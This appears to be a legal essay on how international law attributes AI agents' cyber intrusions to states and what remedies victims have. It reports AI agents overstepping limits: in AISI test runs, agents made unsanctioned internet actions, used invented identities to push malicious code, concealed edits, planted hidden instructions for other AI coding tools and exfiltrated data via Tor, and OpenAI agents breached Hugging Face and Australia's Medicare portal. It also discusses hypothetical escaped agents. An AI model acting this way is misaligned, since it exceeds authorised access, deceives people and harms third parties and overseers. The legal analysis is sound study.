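If a contractor ran the agent, attribution depends on the contractor's legal powers and what the state asked it to do. Under Article 5, the state is responsible for how a contractor uses governmental powers given to it by law, such as intercepting communications, even if the contractor exceeds them. If an intelligence service hired an ordinary firm to get the staff records, the theft is attributable to the state because the service instructed it.

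If a state asked a firm only to study public spending data, the state will usually not be responsible for a break-in. Under the commentaries in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state that gives lawful instructions to private persons does not assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. When a contractor exceeds its instructions, lawyers ask whether the excess was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. An official who gives an agent hacking tools and asks for "whatever the ministry is planning" would struggle to argue that a break-in clearly went beyond the mission. If the state had effective control of the operation, it remains responsible even if the contractor ignored a particular instruction.

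A private laboratory's agent might also break into a system during the laboratory's own test, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. That would not be an act of the laboratory's home state, because regulating a company or buying its products does not amount to instructing or controlling its tests. It would be the state's act if one of the state's ministries had ordered the attack, or if the government later adopted it. Defending the company in public would not amount to adoption. If the government took over the laboratory's access to the hacked ministry's server, that would at least be a new act by the government itself.

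Stolen model weights can mislead an investigator because the model's origin does not identify the attacker. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it without the developer. If criminals steal an American company's weights and use them against the ministry, the attack is the criminals' conduct. It becomes a state's act only if one of the Articles connects them to that state. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights and launches the agent, its own state is responsible. If the United States neglected to protect the weights, it might have breached a different duty.

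An agent with no operator is the hardest case. Boutin writes that a state can be responsible for harm only if the harm originates in human action or omission. A human was involved at some point in almost every agent's history, but if the agent escaped from a private company, nobody acting for a state launched it, and the break-in may not be attributable to any state.

If the agent escaped from an army laboratory, Gaeta's reasoning suggests that the army's state is still responsible for its conduct, but she does not say how long a deployment lasts. An agent that attacks the ministry an hour after leaving the army's servers is clearly still the army's. The connection is much more doubtful if the attack comes two years later, from servers the agent rented with stolen money, and for a purpose no soldier gave it. The case against the state would be stronger if an official had discovered the agent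 in the meantime and chosen to leave it running.

### The AI Security Institute's test runs

In one real case, the operator was a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent must solve a challenge such as finding protected data. Staff gave the agents open internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Staff did not specifically tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or using the internet to get around the challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond its task, but agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed.

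Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other models took none in their 44 runs.

Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. The agent researched the project's maintainers, then used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent developers messages, some with malicious files, and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. Hyrax (2026) reports that the agent signed one message in Danish, apparently because it had identified the recipient as a Danish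 speaker. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them.

The attempts failed. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

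Whether the United Kingdom committed these acts depends first on AISI's legal status. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* describes the institute as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. As part of a ministry, it would be a state organ under Article 4, although Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts it among "independent testing firms", which would come under Article 8.

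The case for attribution would be weaker if AISI were a separate body. Country News reports that AISI gets access to advanced models through voluntary agreements with the companies. Testing models by agreement does not look like the exercise of governmental authority that Article 5 requires.

Under the tool view, the agents' actions count as acts of the United Kingdom because AISI is part of the government and its staff were doing their official work. Boutin's approach leads to the same conclusion, based on people's decisions to open the internet connection and switch off the filters. It doesn't matter that the actions were "unsanctioned", as AISI calls them, or that American companies developed both models.

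Attribution to the United Kingdom seems likely, although no court has considered the question. The United Kingdom could object that AISI deployed its agents against a simulated network, whereas a commander who deploys a weapon wants it to attack something real. But AISI did want the agents to hack, and it connected them to real systems, so the incident looks more like an official activity that staff failed to contain than like something outside their work.

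By contrast, when the same model published its malicious package during one of Anthropic's own tests, that was a private company's conduct and not an act of the United States.

It is much harder to find an international obligation that the United Kingdom breached. GitHub confirmed that the agents had violated its terms of service, but those terms are a contract between the company and its users. Trying to plant malicious code may be a crime under national law without breaching international law. Nothing the agents did came close to a use of force. Nor did they try to coerce another government over matters that are its own to decide, which is what the rule against intervention prohibits.

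Sovereignty is the best candidate. Many governments hold that a cyber operation can violate another state's sovereignty, for example by damaging computers on its territory or interfering with its government's work. The United Kingdom has argued since 2018 that there is no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations.

Even if the rule exists, the facts known so far are a weak basis for a claim. Anyone can propose a change to a public project on GitHub, the maintainer rejected this one, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The message in Danish suggests that at least one recipient was abroad, but an unwelcome email to a programmer does not usually injure the programmer's country. The United Kingdom therefore probably committed no internationally wrongful act, even though the conduct was probably attributable to it.

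AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success. Suppose the maintainer had approved the code, and a Danish ministry had installed the next version of the software and lost its files. The grounds for attribution would be the same, but Denmark could point to damage on its own territory. The two governments would have to argue over whether sovereignty is a binding rule and whether any excuse, such as force majeure, applied. The United Kingdom could not escape responsibility merely by proving that nobody had told the agent to do it.

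## State duties that do not depend on who acted

If AISI had been a private laboratory, its agents' conduct would probably not have been the act of any state. But the laboratory's home state might still have broken international law by failing to prevent or stop the harm. An injured state making this claim has to show what the home state knew and could have done, but it may not have to find out who or what carried out the attack.

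### The Corfu Channel case

A state must take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states from its territory, a duty lawyers call due diligence. The leading case began in October 1946, when two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than forty sailors died. Britain suspected that Yugoslavia had laid the mines, but the ICJ found too little evidence of this and never determined who had.

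In 1949 the court held Albania responsible anyway. Albania had watched the channel closely, so the court concluded that nobody could have laid a minefield there without Albania's knowledge. Yet Albania had not warned the ships. The court said that no state may knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, derives two conditions from the judgment. The state must have known about the harm, and reasonable action must have had a real chance of preventing or reducing it.

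The court also made knowledge easier to prove. Britain could not search Albania for documents, so the court let it rely on circumstantial evidence if it left no room for reasonable doubt. A state with evidence of an attack from foreign servers has the same difficulty. But the court said that control over territory doesn't by itself show that a government knew what was happening there. Albania could see the channel from its lookout posts, whereas few governments watch the traffic of every commercial data centre.

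### Does the duty bind in cyberspace?

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), by legal experts whom CCDCOE invited, treats the duty as binding online. Rule 6 requires due diligence against cyber operations from a state's territory that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end these operations. When a private group is behind an operation, the experts ask whether it would have been unlawful if the host state had carried it out. This test also works for an agent with no operator, because the answer doesn't depend on who launched the operation.

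The manual is not a treaty, and governments disagree about whether the duty is binding. CCDCOE's *Due diligence* lists Australia, France, Germany, Japan and eight other states as endorsing a binding obligation. The African Union, which has 55 member states, takes the same view. Canada, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have described due diligence as a voluntary norm. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, is in neither group.

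Israel objects that states have done too little to create a binding rule. In a statement on the Cyber Policy Portal, it says that national emergency response teams share information voluntarily and that it has seen no widespread practice beyond this. This would be a strong argument if cyberspace needed its own rule, because a customary rule forms only when states act in a certain way in the belief that the law obliges them to. Costa Rica replies that the general duty applies online as it does offline. Servers are on some state's territory, just as the mines were, so it is hard to see why they should be exempt.

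The International Law Commission may clarify the matter. It took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings to lead the work. In *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, Ridings (2026) says that scholars increasingly see due diligence as a standard for judging how well a state has met another obligation. If they are right, an injured state must also identify that obligation.

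### What the state knew and could have done

A UN expert group agreed in 2021 that a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of the wrongful operation or "has been notified in good faith". It did not require states to monitor all activity on their networks. Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic and the African Union also treat what a state should have known as knowledge. Austria's standard is what one can expect of an average "good government".

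Austria gives an example close to the health ministry's problem. Criminals encrypt a foreign ministry's files, and the victim traces the activity to another country but cannot attribute it to that country's government. The victim notifies the government, which rejects the allegation and violates its duty by refusing to investigate. The health ministry could likewise send its log to the neighbouring country from which the requests came, and the neighbour could no longer claim ignorance.

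Coco and Dias (2024), in *‘Handle with Care’*, take a broader view of what a state should know. They argue that because AI is known to fail in situations it was not trained for, a state may reasonably be deemed to know of harm from using it in such situations. But knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is very different from knowing about a particular break-in under way, as Albania knew about a particular minefield. Coco and Dias's argument is stronger when a state has specific warnings, such as a laboratory's reports that its agents keep escaping from tests.

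A state that knows of a harmful operation must make a reasonable effort to stop it, but it need not succeed. Canada would not expect a country with limited technical means to respond to an operation it had failed to detect, but would expect a response once the country knew. Austria thinks a state must at least inform the victim. Costa Rica's examples of diligence include cybercrime laws and an emergency response team. A state can't decide for itself how much care is enough, because what due diligence requires in a particular situation "should be determined objectively", according to the ICJ's climate opinion, as quoted by Columbia Law School.

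The harm must also be serious. Denmark excludes inconveniences and minor disruptions, and the Czech Republic requires "serious adverse consequences", which could include non-physical harm to hospitals. The theft of a budget table and 3,000 staff records might not qualify. The ministry would have a better claim if the intruder had shut down hospital systems.

### A laboratory, a data centre and an escaped copy

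An AI company's home state can often do the most, because it can order the company to stop a test, preserve its records and warn victims. But a government does not automatically know what a company knows. It could try to stay ignorant by not asking companies to report incidents, although ignorance would be a weaker defence where the law also counts what the government should have known.

Under Australia's own published position, the United States would have failed in its duty of due diligence in the Medicare case only if it knew of the breach and could have stopped it. No published account suggests that American officials knew of the breach before OpenAI discovered it in August. Australia would therefore struggle to show such a failure, even if the United States accepted that it had this duty.

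A state that hosts a data centre may have no connection to the agent's developer or operator, but it can still act through the company that runs the machines. Luo (2026) proposes that states meet their duty by regulating such companies, which can identify customers, keep records, monitor certain uses and restrict access. The requirements would depend on how severe and likely the harm is, knowledge of the risk, and how much control the company has. Luo does not claim that international law imposes a general duty of due diligence on the companies themselves.

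In the health ministry's case, the neighbouring government could have the hosting firm disconnect the machine and preserve its storage. The firm could do this without knowing who was behind the agent, and the preserved files might help investigators find out.

An uncontrolled agent may have copies in many countries, and each host state is responsible only for what it could reasonably do about the copies within its reach. The agent might therefore survive even if every state does what the law requires. For example, if ten states each host one copy and each has an independent 90 percent chance of removing it before it spreads, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35 percent.

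### The duty to prevent transboundary harm

The duty in *Corfu Channel* concerns harmful acts that a state knows or should know about. Another duty applies earlier, to lawful activities that carry a risk of harm abroad. It goes back to the *Trail Smelter* case, in which sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter in Canada drifted into the United States and damaged crops and trees. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that a state may not let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. Canada had agreed to arbitration, and nobody doubted where the fumes came from.

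In 2001, the year it completed its Articles on State Responsibility, the International Law Commission (2001) also adopted articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. These are not a treaty either. They require a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least to minimise the risk. The main steps are:

1. *Authorisation.* Operators need the state's permission before they begin the activity or make a major change to it.
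2. *Risk assessment.* The state bases its decision on an assessment of the possible harm to people, property and the environment in other countries.
3. *Notice.* If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state informs the countries likely to be affected and gives them up to six months to reply before it decides.
4. *Consultation.* The states discuss preventive measures. The affected states have no veto, but the state of origin must consider their interests if it goes ahead.

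A state can fail to take these steps before anything has gone wrong. In 2015 the ICJ held that Costa Rica should have assessed the environmental impact of a road along its border with Nicaragua, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. If a similar duty applied to AI tests, an injured state could complain about a missing assessment without identifying an attacker or showing that an attack had occurred.

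### Whether frontier AI fits

The commission chose not to list the activities its articles cover, partly because new technology would soon make a list out of date. The articles cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm as well as those with a high probability of significant harm. A laboratory that trains agents to hack, or tests how well they do it, while they have internet access might therefore seem to be covered.

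However, the articles apply only to harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". Smoke from a smelter clearly meets this condition. If an AI agent being tested disabled a foreign water plant and flooded a town, the damage would be physical, but it is debatable whether it would be a physical consequence of the test. The articles would be much harder to apply to the copying of staff records. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* connects AI to the law of transboundary harm through data centres' carbon emissions and water use, but that connection does not help the victim of a computer break-in.

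Coco and Dias argue that the customary duty is broader than the articles and covers at least some non-physical harm. Costa Rica agrees, and says the duty covers harm caused through computer networks. Coco and Dias cite past disputes and agreements involving anxiety about nuclear damage, the cost of relocating people and revenue lost when borders were drawn. These precedents are weak support for a claim about stolen data, because nuclear anxiety arises from a physical danger, and revenue lost in a border settlement has little in common with a computer intrusion.

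Even if the duty applied, some of the steps would be hard to carry out. It is unclear whom the state should notify, because an escaped agent could reach almost any country, whereas a smelter's neighbours are easy to identify. A six-month wait could also be longer than the test. The articles let a state withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, which could cover much of what other countries would want to know about a frontier model. Authorisation and risk assessment would be easier to adapt, because a government can require both without consulting other countries.

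Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the International Law Commission, warns in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* that rules developed for the environment may fit general international law only "through distortion". But he also thinks that better technology raises the standard for what a state should know, including in cyberspace.

### Cosmos 954 and liability without fault

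All of these duties leave room to argue about whether a state was careful enough. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, however, a launching state must pay for damage that its space object causes on the Earth's surface, even if it took every precaution. Launching states include the state that launches the object, any state that arranges the launch, and the state whose territory or facility is used. If there are several, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

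In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada did not have to prove that the Soviet Union had designed or operated the satellite badly. The owner was also known, because the Soviet Union had told the United Nations about the launch two months before the crash.

Canada claimed about C$6 million, mostly for finding and removing the debris. Nobody had been injured. The convention imposed strict liability, so Canada did not have to prove fault, but the governments disagreed over whether the cost of the clean-up counted as damage. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

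### What an AI equivalent would need

A similar rule for AI would first have to specify which state is liable for harm a model causes. Suppose a Brazilian firm modifies a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on rented machines in Ireland. The rule could make China, Brazil or Ireland pay, or let the victim claim from any of them. Holding the original developer's state liable would be simple, but it might make China pay for crimes by people it had no power to stop.

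The victim would then have to link the agent to a registered model. This is harder than identifying a satellite, which other countries can track in orbit and which cannot copy itself. A government could register a hash of a model's weights, but changing a single weight would change the hash. The registry would need a fingerprint that survives modification and that investigators can recognise without the weights, since the victim usually sees only the agent's requests. Without such a fingerprint, strict liability would help mainly when the developer or operator came forward, or when investigators found the machine running the model.

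The rule would also have to define damage. The space convention covers death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property, so copied staff records would probably not qualify. It also reduces or removes liability where the victim's own gross negligence caused the damage. Under a similar provision, the health ministry's claim might be reduced or barred because its contractor left a password in a public code repository.

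Recent legal work mostly identifies the gap or focuses on private liability. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that researchers have paid much more attention to preventing AI harm than to compensation and liability afterwards, including when the harm crosses borders. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar, 2025) draws on rules from nuclear energy, aviation software and healthcare to propose safety documentation and accountability for frontier AI developers rather than states. An earlier thesis, *Machines Making Decisions* (Kyyrönen, 2015), suggests that liability rules might apply when a state's use of an autonomous system causes damage without breaking international law.

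Making developers or operators pay is probably more realistic than making states pay. The Soviet Union and the United States could accept strict liability for satellites because launches were few and easy to trace. A state with many AI companies would face much less predictable liability, particularly for open-weight models. If companies were liable instead, a victim would still have to identify the right one, and might have trouble collecting if it had gone bankrupt or was beyond the reach of the victim's courts. A state guarantee or compulsory insurance could help victims collect, but would not help them identify the company.

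### What the injured state still has to prove

None of these rules requires the victim to find out who ordered an attack, or whether anyone did. The evidence they do require varies.

| Rule | What the injured state must show |
|---|---|
| Due diligence | The operation came from or through the state's territory and seriously affected the victim's rights; the state knew or should have known, and did not take reasonable steps |
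| Prevention of transboundary harm | The activity took place within the state's territory, jurisdiction or control and carried a risk of significant physical harm; the state did not take the required precautions |
| Strict liability, as for satellites | The object belonged to a launching state and caused damage that the rule covers |

Of these duties, due diligence reduces the attribution problem the most in a case like the health ministry's. Routing traffic through a neighbouring country may hide the operator, but that country still has a duty to act once the ministry notifies it. Investigators only need to show that the traffic passed through the country, which is much easier than identifying a sponsor.

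The ministry might win such a claim and still receive little or no compensation. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the ICJ awarded no money for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide, because Bosnia had not proved that action by Serbia would have averted the killings. If the neighbour ignored a warning that arrived after the agent had copied the staff records, the ministry would have the same difficulty. It would have a better claim for any harm the agent did after the warning.

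A due diligence claim may also understate what happened. If the neighbour's own intelligence service had ordered the break-in, a finding that the neighbour failed to stop it would be true but would leave out the more serious wrong. To prove that wrong, the ministry would again need evidence of who gave the order.

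## What responses each finding permits

A government may have to respond to an attack before it knows who is behind it. It can always secure its own systems, but a measure that violates another country's rights needs a legal justification, and most justifications depend on who was responsible.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In spring 2025 the US research organisation RAND began testing how officials might respond to a cyberattack of unknown origin. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people had died in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was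 responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories for unknown reasons.

The participants wanted different responses depending on whom they suspected. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an uncontrolled AI agent was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first week could have been hard to reverse a week later.

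Participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour more aggressive responses. A government may therefore feel the most pressure to act when it has little evidence.

Some options made sense whoever was responsible. Participants wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government can do most of this on its own territory, where it rarely needs a justification under international law. Participants also wanted better ways to identify an agent's owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue agents, too.

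Four role-played runs can show which questions experienced people ask, but not what a government would probably do. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials, and in one run nine of the 12 were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues do not report how many people preferred each option. All the participants played American officials, so nobody could respond as China might have. The second turn also gave them the answer, so the runs do not show what they would have done if analysts had been only 60 percent sure. The finding that the responses were incompatible is more reliable, because it depends on the options themselves and not on who took part.

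### Countermeasures against a responsible state

If a foreign intelligence service ordered the break-in at the health ministry, the ministry's government could take countermeasures, such as withholding a payment it owes under a treaty or breaking into the service's servers to delete the stolen staff records.

Under the Articles on State Responsibility, a government may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrong, and only to make that state stop or repair the harm. Countermeasures must be proportionate, and reversible as far as possible. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. The injured government must first call on the other state to comply. It must also announce its plans and offer to negotiate, unless the case is urgent.

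The injured government may use countermeasures to press a demand, not to punish. The agent left the ministry's server after about forty minutes, so there may be no intrusion left to stop, but the government could still demand that the other state delete the records or pay compensation.

Under the International Law Commission's commentary, a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If the accused state turns out not to be responsible, the countermeasure may be a wrongful act, even if the mistake was honest. In the worked example, the ministry's investigators put the probability of state direction at 64 percent before the developer's logs arrived. A government that took countermeasures on that basis would have a 36 percent chance of targeting a state that had not directed the attack.

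A less certain government can start with retorsion, which means unfriendly acts that are lawful anyway. It might end voluntary aid or expel diplomats, as the United States did when it expelled 35 Russian officials in December 2016 after the hack of the Democratic National Committee. A wrong accusation would still damage relations, but the expulsion would not break the law.

If the neighbouring state ignored a warning about the server, the ministry's government might be able to take countermeasures against it without knowing who sent the agent. This would be permitted only if due diligence is a binding duty. The countermeasures would also have to be proportionate to the neighbour's failure to act, which is a lesser wrong than ordering the attack.

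### Necessity when nobody is to blame

Suppose instead that an uncontrolled agent is running on a rented server in the neighbouring country and shutting down the ministry's hospital systems. If no state has done anything wrong, the ministry's government cannot take countermeasures. It might still break into the server to stop the agent and plead necessity, a defence for breaching an obligation to a state that may be entirely innocent. The Articles set strict conditions:

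- *Grave and imminent danger to an essential interest.* Keeping hospitals running would qualify, but protecting a budget table would not.
- *No other way to prevent the harm.* The plea fails if the hosting firm or the neighbour's government would disconnect the server in time, even if asking them is less convenient.
- *No serious harm to the other state's essential interests.* The government could not shut down the server if it also ran the neighbour's ambulance service.
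- *No contribution to the emergency.* The ministry's leaked password might count against it, although the commentary disregards minor contributions.

Courts and governments have applied necessity to environmental dangers. In 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British waters and began leaking. After other measures failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. The ship was registered in Liberia, but no state protested. In 1997 the ICJ rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a dam project it had agreed with Czechoslovakia, because the court found that the environmental dangers were too uncertain and not imminent.

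A government that only fears what an escaped agent might do is closer to Hungary's position. It would have a much better case if the agent were already shutting down hospitals, though it might still have to compensate the owner's state for damage to the server.

Necessity is also a poor justification for military action. Participants in the RAND exercise considered measures against the agents ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. Firing such a weapon at a foreign data centre would probably be a use of force, which the Articles' rules on necessity do not excuse.

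### Self-defence

The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence if an "armed attack" occurs. In *Nicaragua v. United States* the ICJ reserved this term for the gravest uses of force. Many governments accept that a cyber operation can qualify if it kills people or destroys property on the scale of a conventional attack. The deaths in the RAND scenario might meet this standard, but the theft of the health ministry's records would not.

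Force must also be necessary and proportionate to the attack. Even if China had caused the deaths in Los Angeles, the United States would not automatically have been entitled to strike Chinese forces near Taiwan. But it could have sent more ships to international waters in the region, which is lawful even if no armed attack has occurred.

A state that uses force in self-defence has to prove who attacked it. In 1987 a missile hit a US-flagged tanker near Kuwait, and in 1988 a mine damaged an American warship in the Persian Gulf. The United States blamed Iran and destroyed Iranian oil platforms after each incident. In 2003 the ICJ found that the United States had not proved Iran's responsibility for either attack. It described some of the evidence about the mine as "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The court therefore rejected the US claim of self-defence.

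Lawyers disagree about whether a state can use force in self-defence against attackers who don't act for another state. The UN Charter does not say that the attacker must be a state. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence, and the United States invoked it against al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. The United States and some of its allies have since argued that they may use force in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop such a group. Other governments reject this, and a 2004 advisory opinion by the International Court of Justice described self-defence as a response to an attack by one state on another.

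An uncontrolled AI agent would add a new question to this dispute. Al-Qaeda had leaders who decided to attack, but an agent may have nobody behind it, so even lawyers who accept self-defence against terrorists would have to decide whether software can commit an armed attack. A missile aimed at the agent would in practice hit a data centre in a country that might have done nothing wrong. If that country were willing to disconnect the machines, force would not be necessary.

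### Criminal law and mutual assistance

If a gang sent the agent to the health ministry, the usual response is prosecution. The main treaty is the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, whose parties include Australia and the United States. It requires its parties to criminalise intentional access to a computer system without right. Prosecutors could charge the gang members who sent the agent, but probably not the consulting firm's staff, who never intended a break-in.

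The convention also requires countries to hold a company liable if poor supervision allowed a "natural person" under its authority to commit an offence for its benefit. An AI agent is not a natural person, so the convention does not require countries to extend this liability to acts by AI agents, though a country can write a broader law that does.

Police can ask foreign authorities for evidence through mutual legal assistance. This often takes months, and many countries help only if the act is also a crime under their own law. Under the convention, police can have computer data preserved more quickly, before they make a formal request. They must be investigating an offence, but they don't need a named suspect. This is useful when an AI agent carries out an intrusion, because a provider might otherwise delete the prompts before anyone knows which of the four explanations is correct.

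Investigators can make such requests while they suspect that a human ordered the break-in. If they conclude that nobody did, they may lose the legal basis for requesting more records, just when a regulator would want to know what went wrong. If the suspects work for a foreign intelligence service, that country is unlikely to help.

### Regulation, civil suits and the four explanations

Regulators and civil courts can hold a company responsible for carelessness if its agent carried out the break-in and reasonable precautions would have prevented it, even if nobody intended the break-in. The details vary by country, and a foreign government may have trouble enforcing a judgment against a company with no property on its territory.

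The following table compares the main response to each explanation for the break-in at the health ministry.

| Explanation | Main legal basis | Whom it reaches | Evidence needed | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State direction | Countermeasures; self-defence if there was an armed attack | The responsible state | A breach that is legally the state's act | The victim breaks the law itself and may start a conflict |
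| Criminal direction | Prosecution and mutual assistance | The people who gave the order | An identifiable suspect who intended the break-in | An innocent person goes on trial, or a state sponsor escapes |
| Overreach | Regulation or a civil suit | The operator or developer | A link to the company, and inadequate precautions | A careful company pays, or a front company passes as a careless one |
| Lost control | Cooperation with host states; necessity in an emergency | The machines running the agent, whoever owns them | Grave and imminent danger, and no other way to stop it | An uninvolved country suffers damage, or a hidden operator goes free |

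The government does not have to choose one row immediately. It could ask for the data to be preserved as part of a criminal investigation, ask the neighbour to disconnect the server, and hold off on countermeasures until it knows more. A missile strike based on a mistaken finding cannot be undone, whereas courts and regulators can often correct a mistake on appeal.

### What Australia did about the Medicare breach

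Australia has had to choose a response to a real case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* is based on almost 100 pages of government emails and texts that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released in parliament on 23 November 2026. OpenAI's agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare statistics portal in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). According to OpenAI, the agent made the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

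OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, so it waited at least 29 days before telling Australia. It then emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Some of the remaining delay was on the Australian side:

| Date in September | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 | Staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
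| 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability, informs the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline |
| 16 | The directorate, an intelligence agency, contacts OpenAI |
| 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of the breach |

Officials initially classified the incident as "low impact" and told the minister that it had no regulatory implications. They also worried that OpenAI might announce it before the government did. Services Australia's security chief planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

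After Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public, Australia held OpenAI answerable. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry into AI in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon began with an apology and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts, but accepted that it should have given partial information sooner. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

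By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. Anthropic told the inquiry that it knew of no such incidents on Australian government sites. Al Bayan's *تحقيق أسترالي مع «أوبن إيه.آي» و«أنثروبيك»* reports that a separate Senate inquiry, into the effects of AI and data centres, also asked Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to appear.

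Australia does not appear to have made any claim against the United States. It would have had little legal basis for one, since a private company ran the agent and there is no public evidence that the US government knew in time. Australian security staff contacted OpenAI directly.

Criminal law was also hard to apply. In October the government was considering whether the breach had violated Australian law. The Criminal Code prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data, but only if the offender intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. Available accounts suggest that nobody at OpenAI had that intent and knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic also had no clear duty to report breaches. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, they told parliament that they could currently choose whether to notify victims, and that they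 would welcome a law requiring it.

On 10 November Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a rapid government review. He promised mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and a regulator that can evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

Officials will also consider new criminal penalties, including a separate offence of failure to prevent, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. Despite that headline, Albanese promised only "consideration" of criminal law reform. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, under which a company can be guilty when someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. With an equivalent offence for AI, prosecutors could focus on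 the company's precautions instead of its intent, but they would still have to identify the company.

HeadTopics reports that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for the Medicare breach, which Albanese described as minor. Companies that report in time are expected to receive some protection from penalties. This protection may be sensible if governments often depend on a developer to tell them about a breach, but it helps little when an operator does not intend to report.

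### American proceedings against developers

Authorities in the US, OpenAI's home country, have also treated the incidents as a matter of company conduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the agency will examine whether they engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, including possible harm to consumers from rogue AI systems. The FTC had taken early steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October. Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents* reports that it also planned to demand information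 from METR, one of the two organisations that reviewed the Hugging Face transcripts.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson says he avoids "anthropomorphizing" AI tools. In his view, when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. This reasoning is persuasive when an operator orders a break-in, but OpenAI did not tell its agent to break into Medicare. To hold OpenAI responsible, a regulator would need a different argument, such as that the company supervised the agent badly or misled people about its safety.

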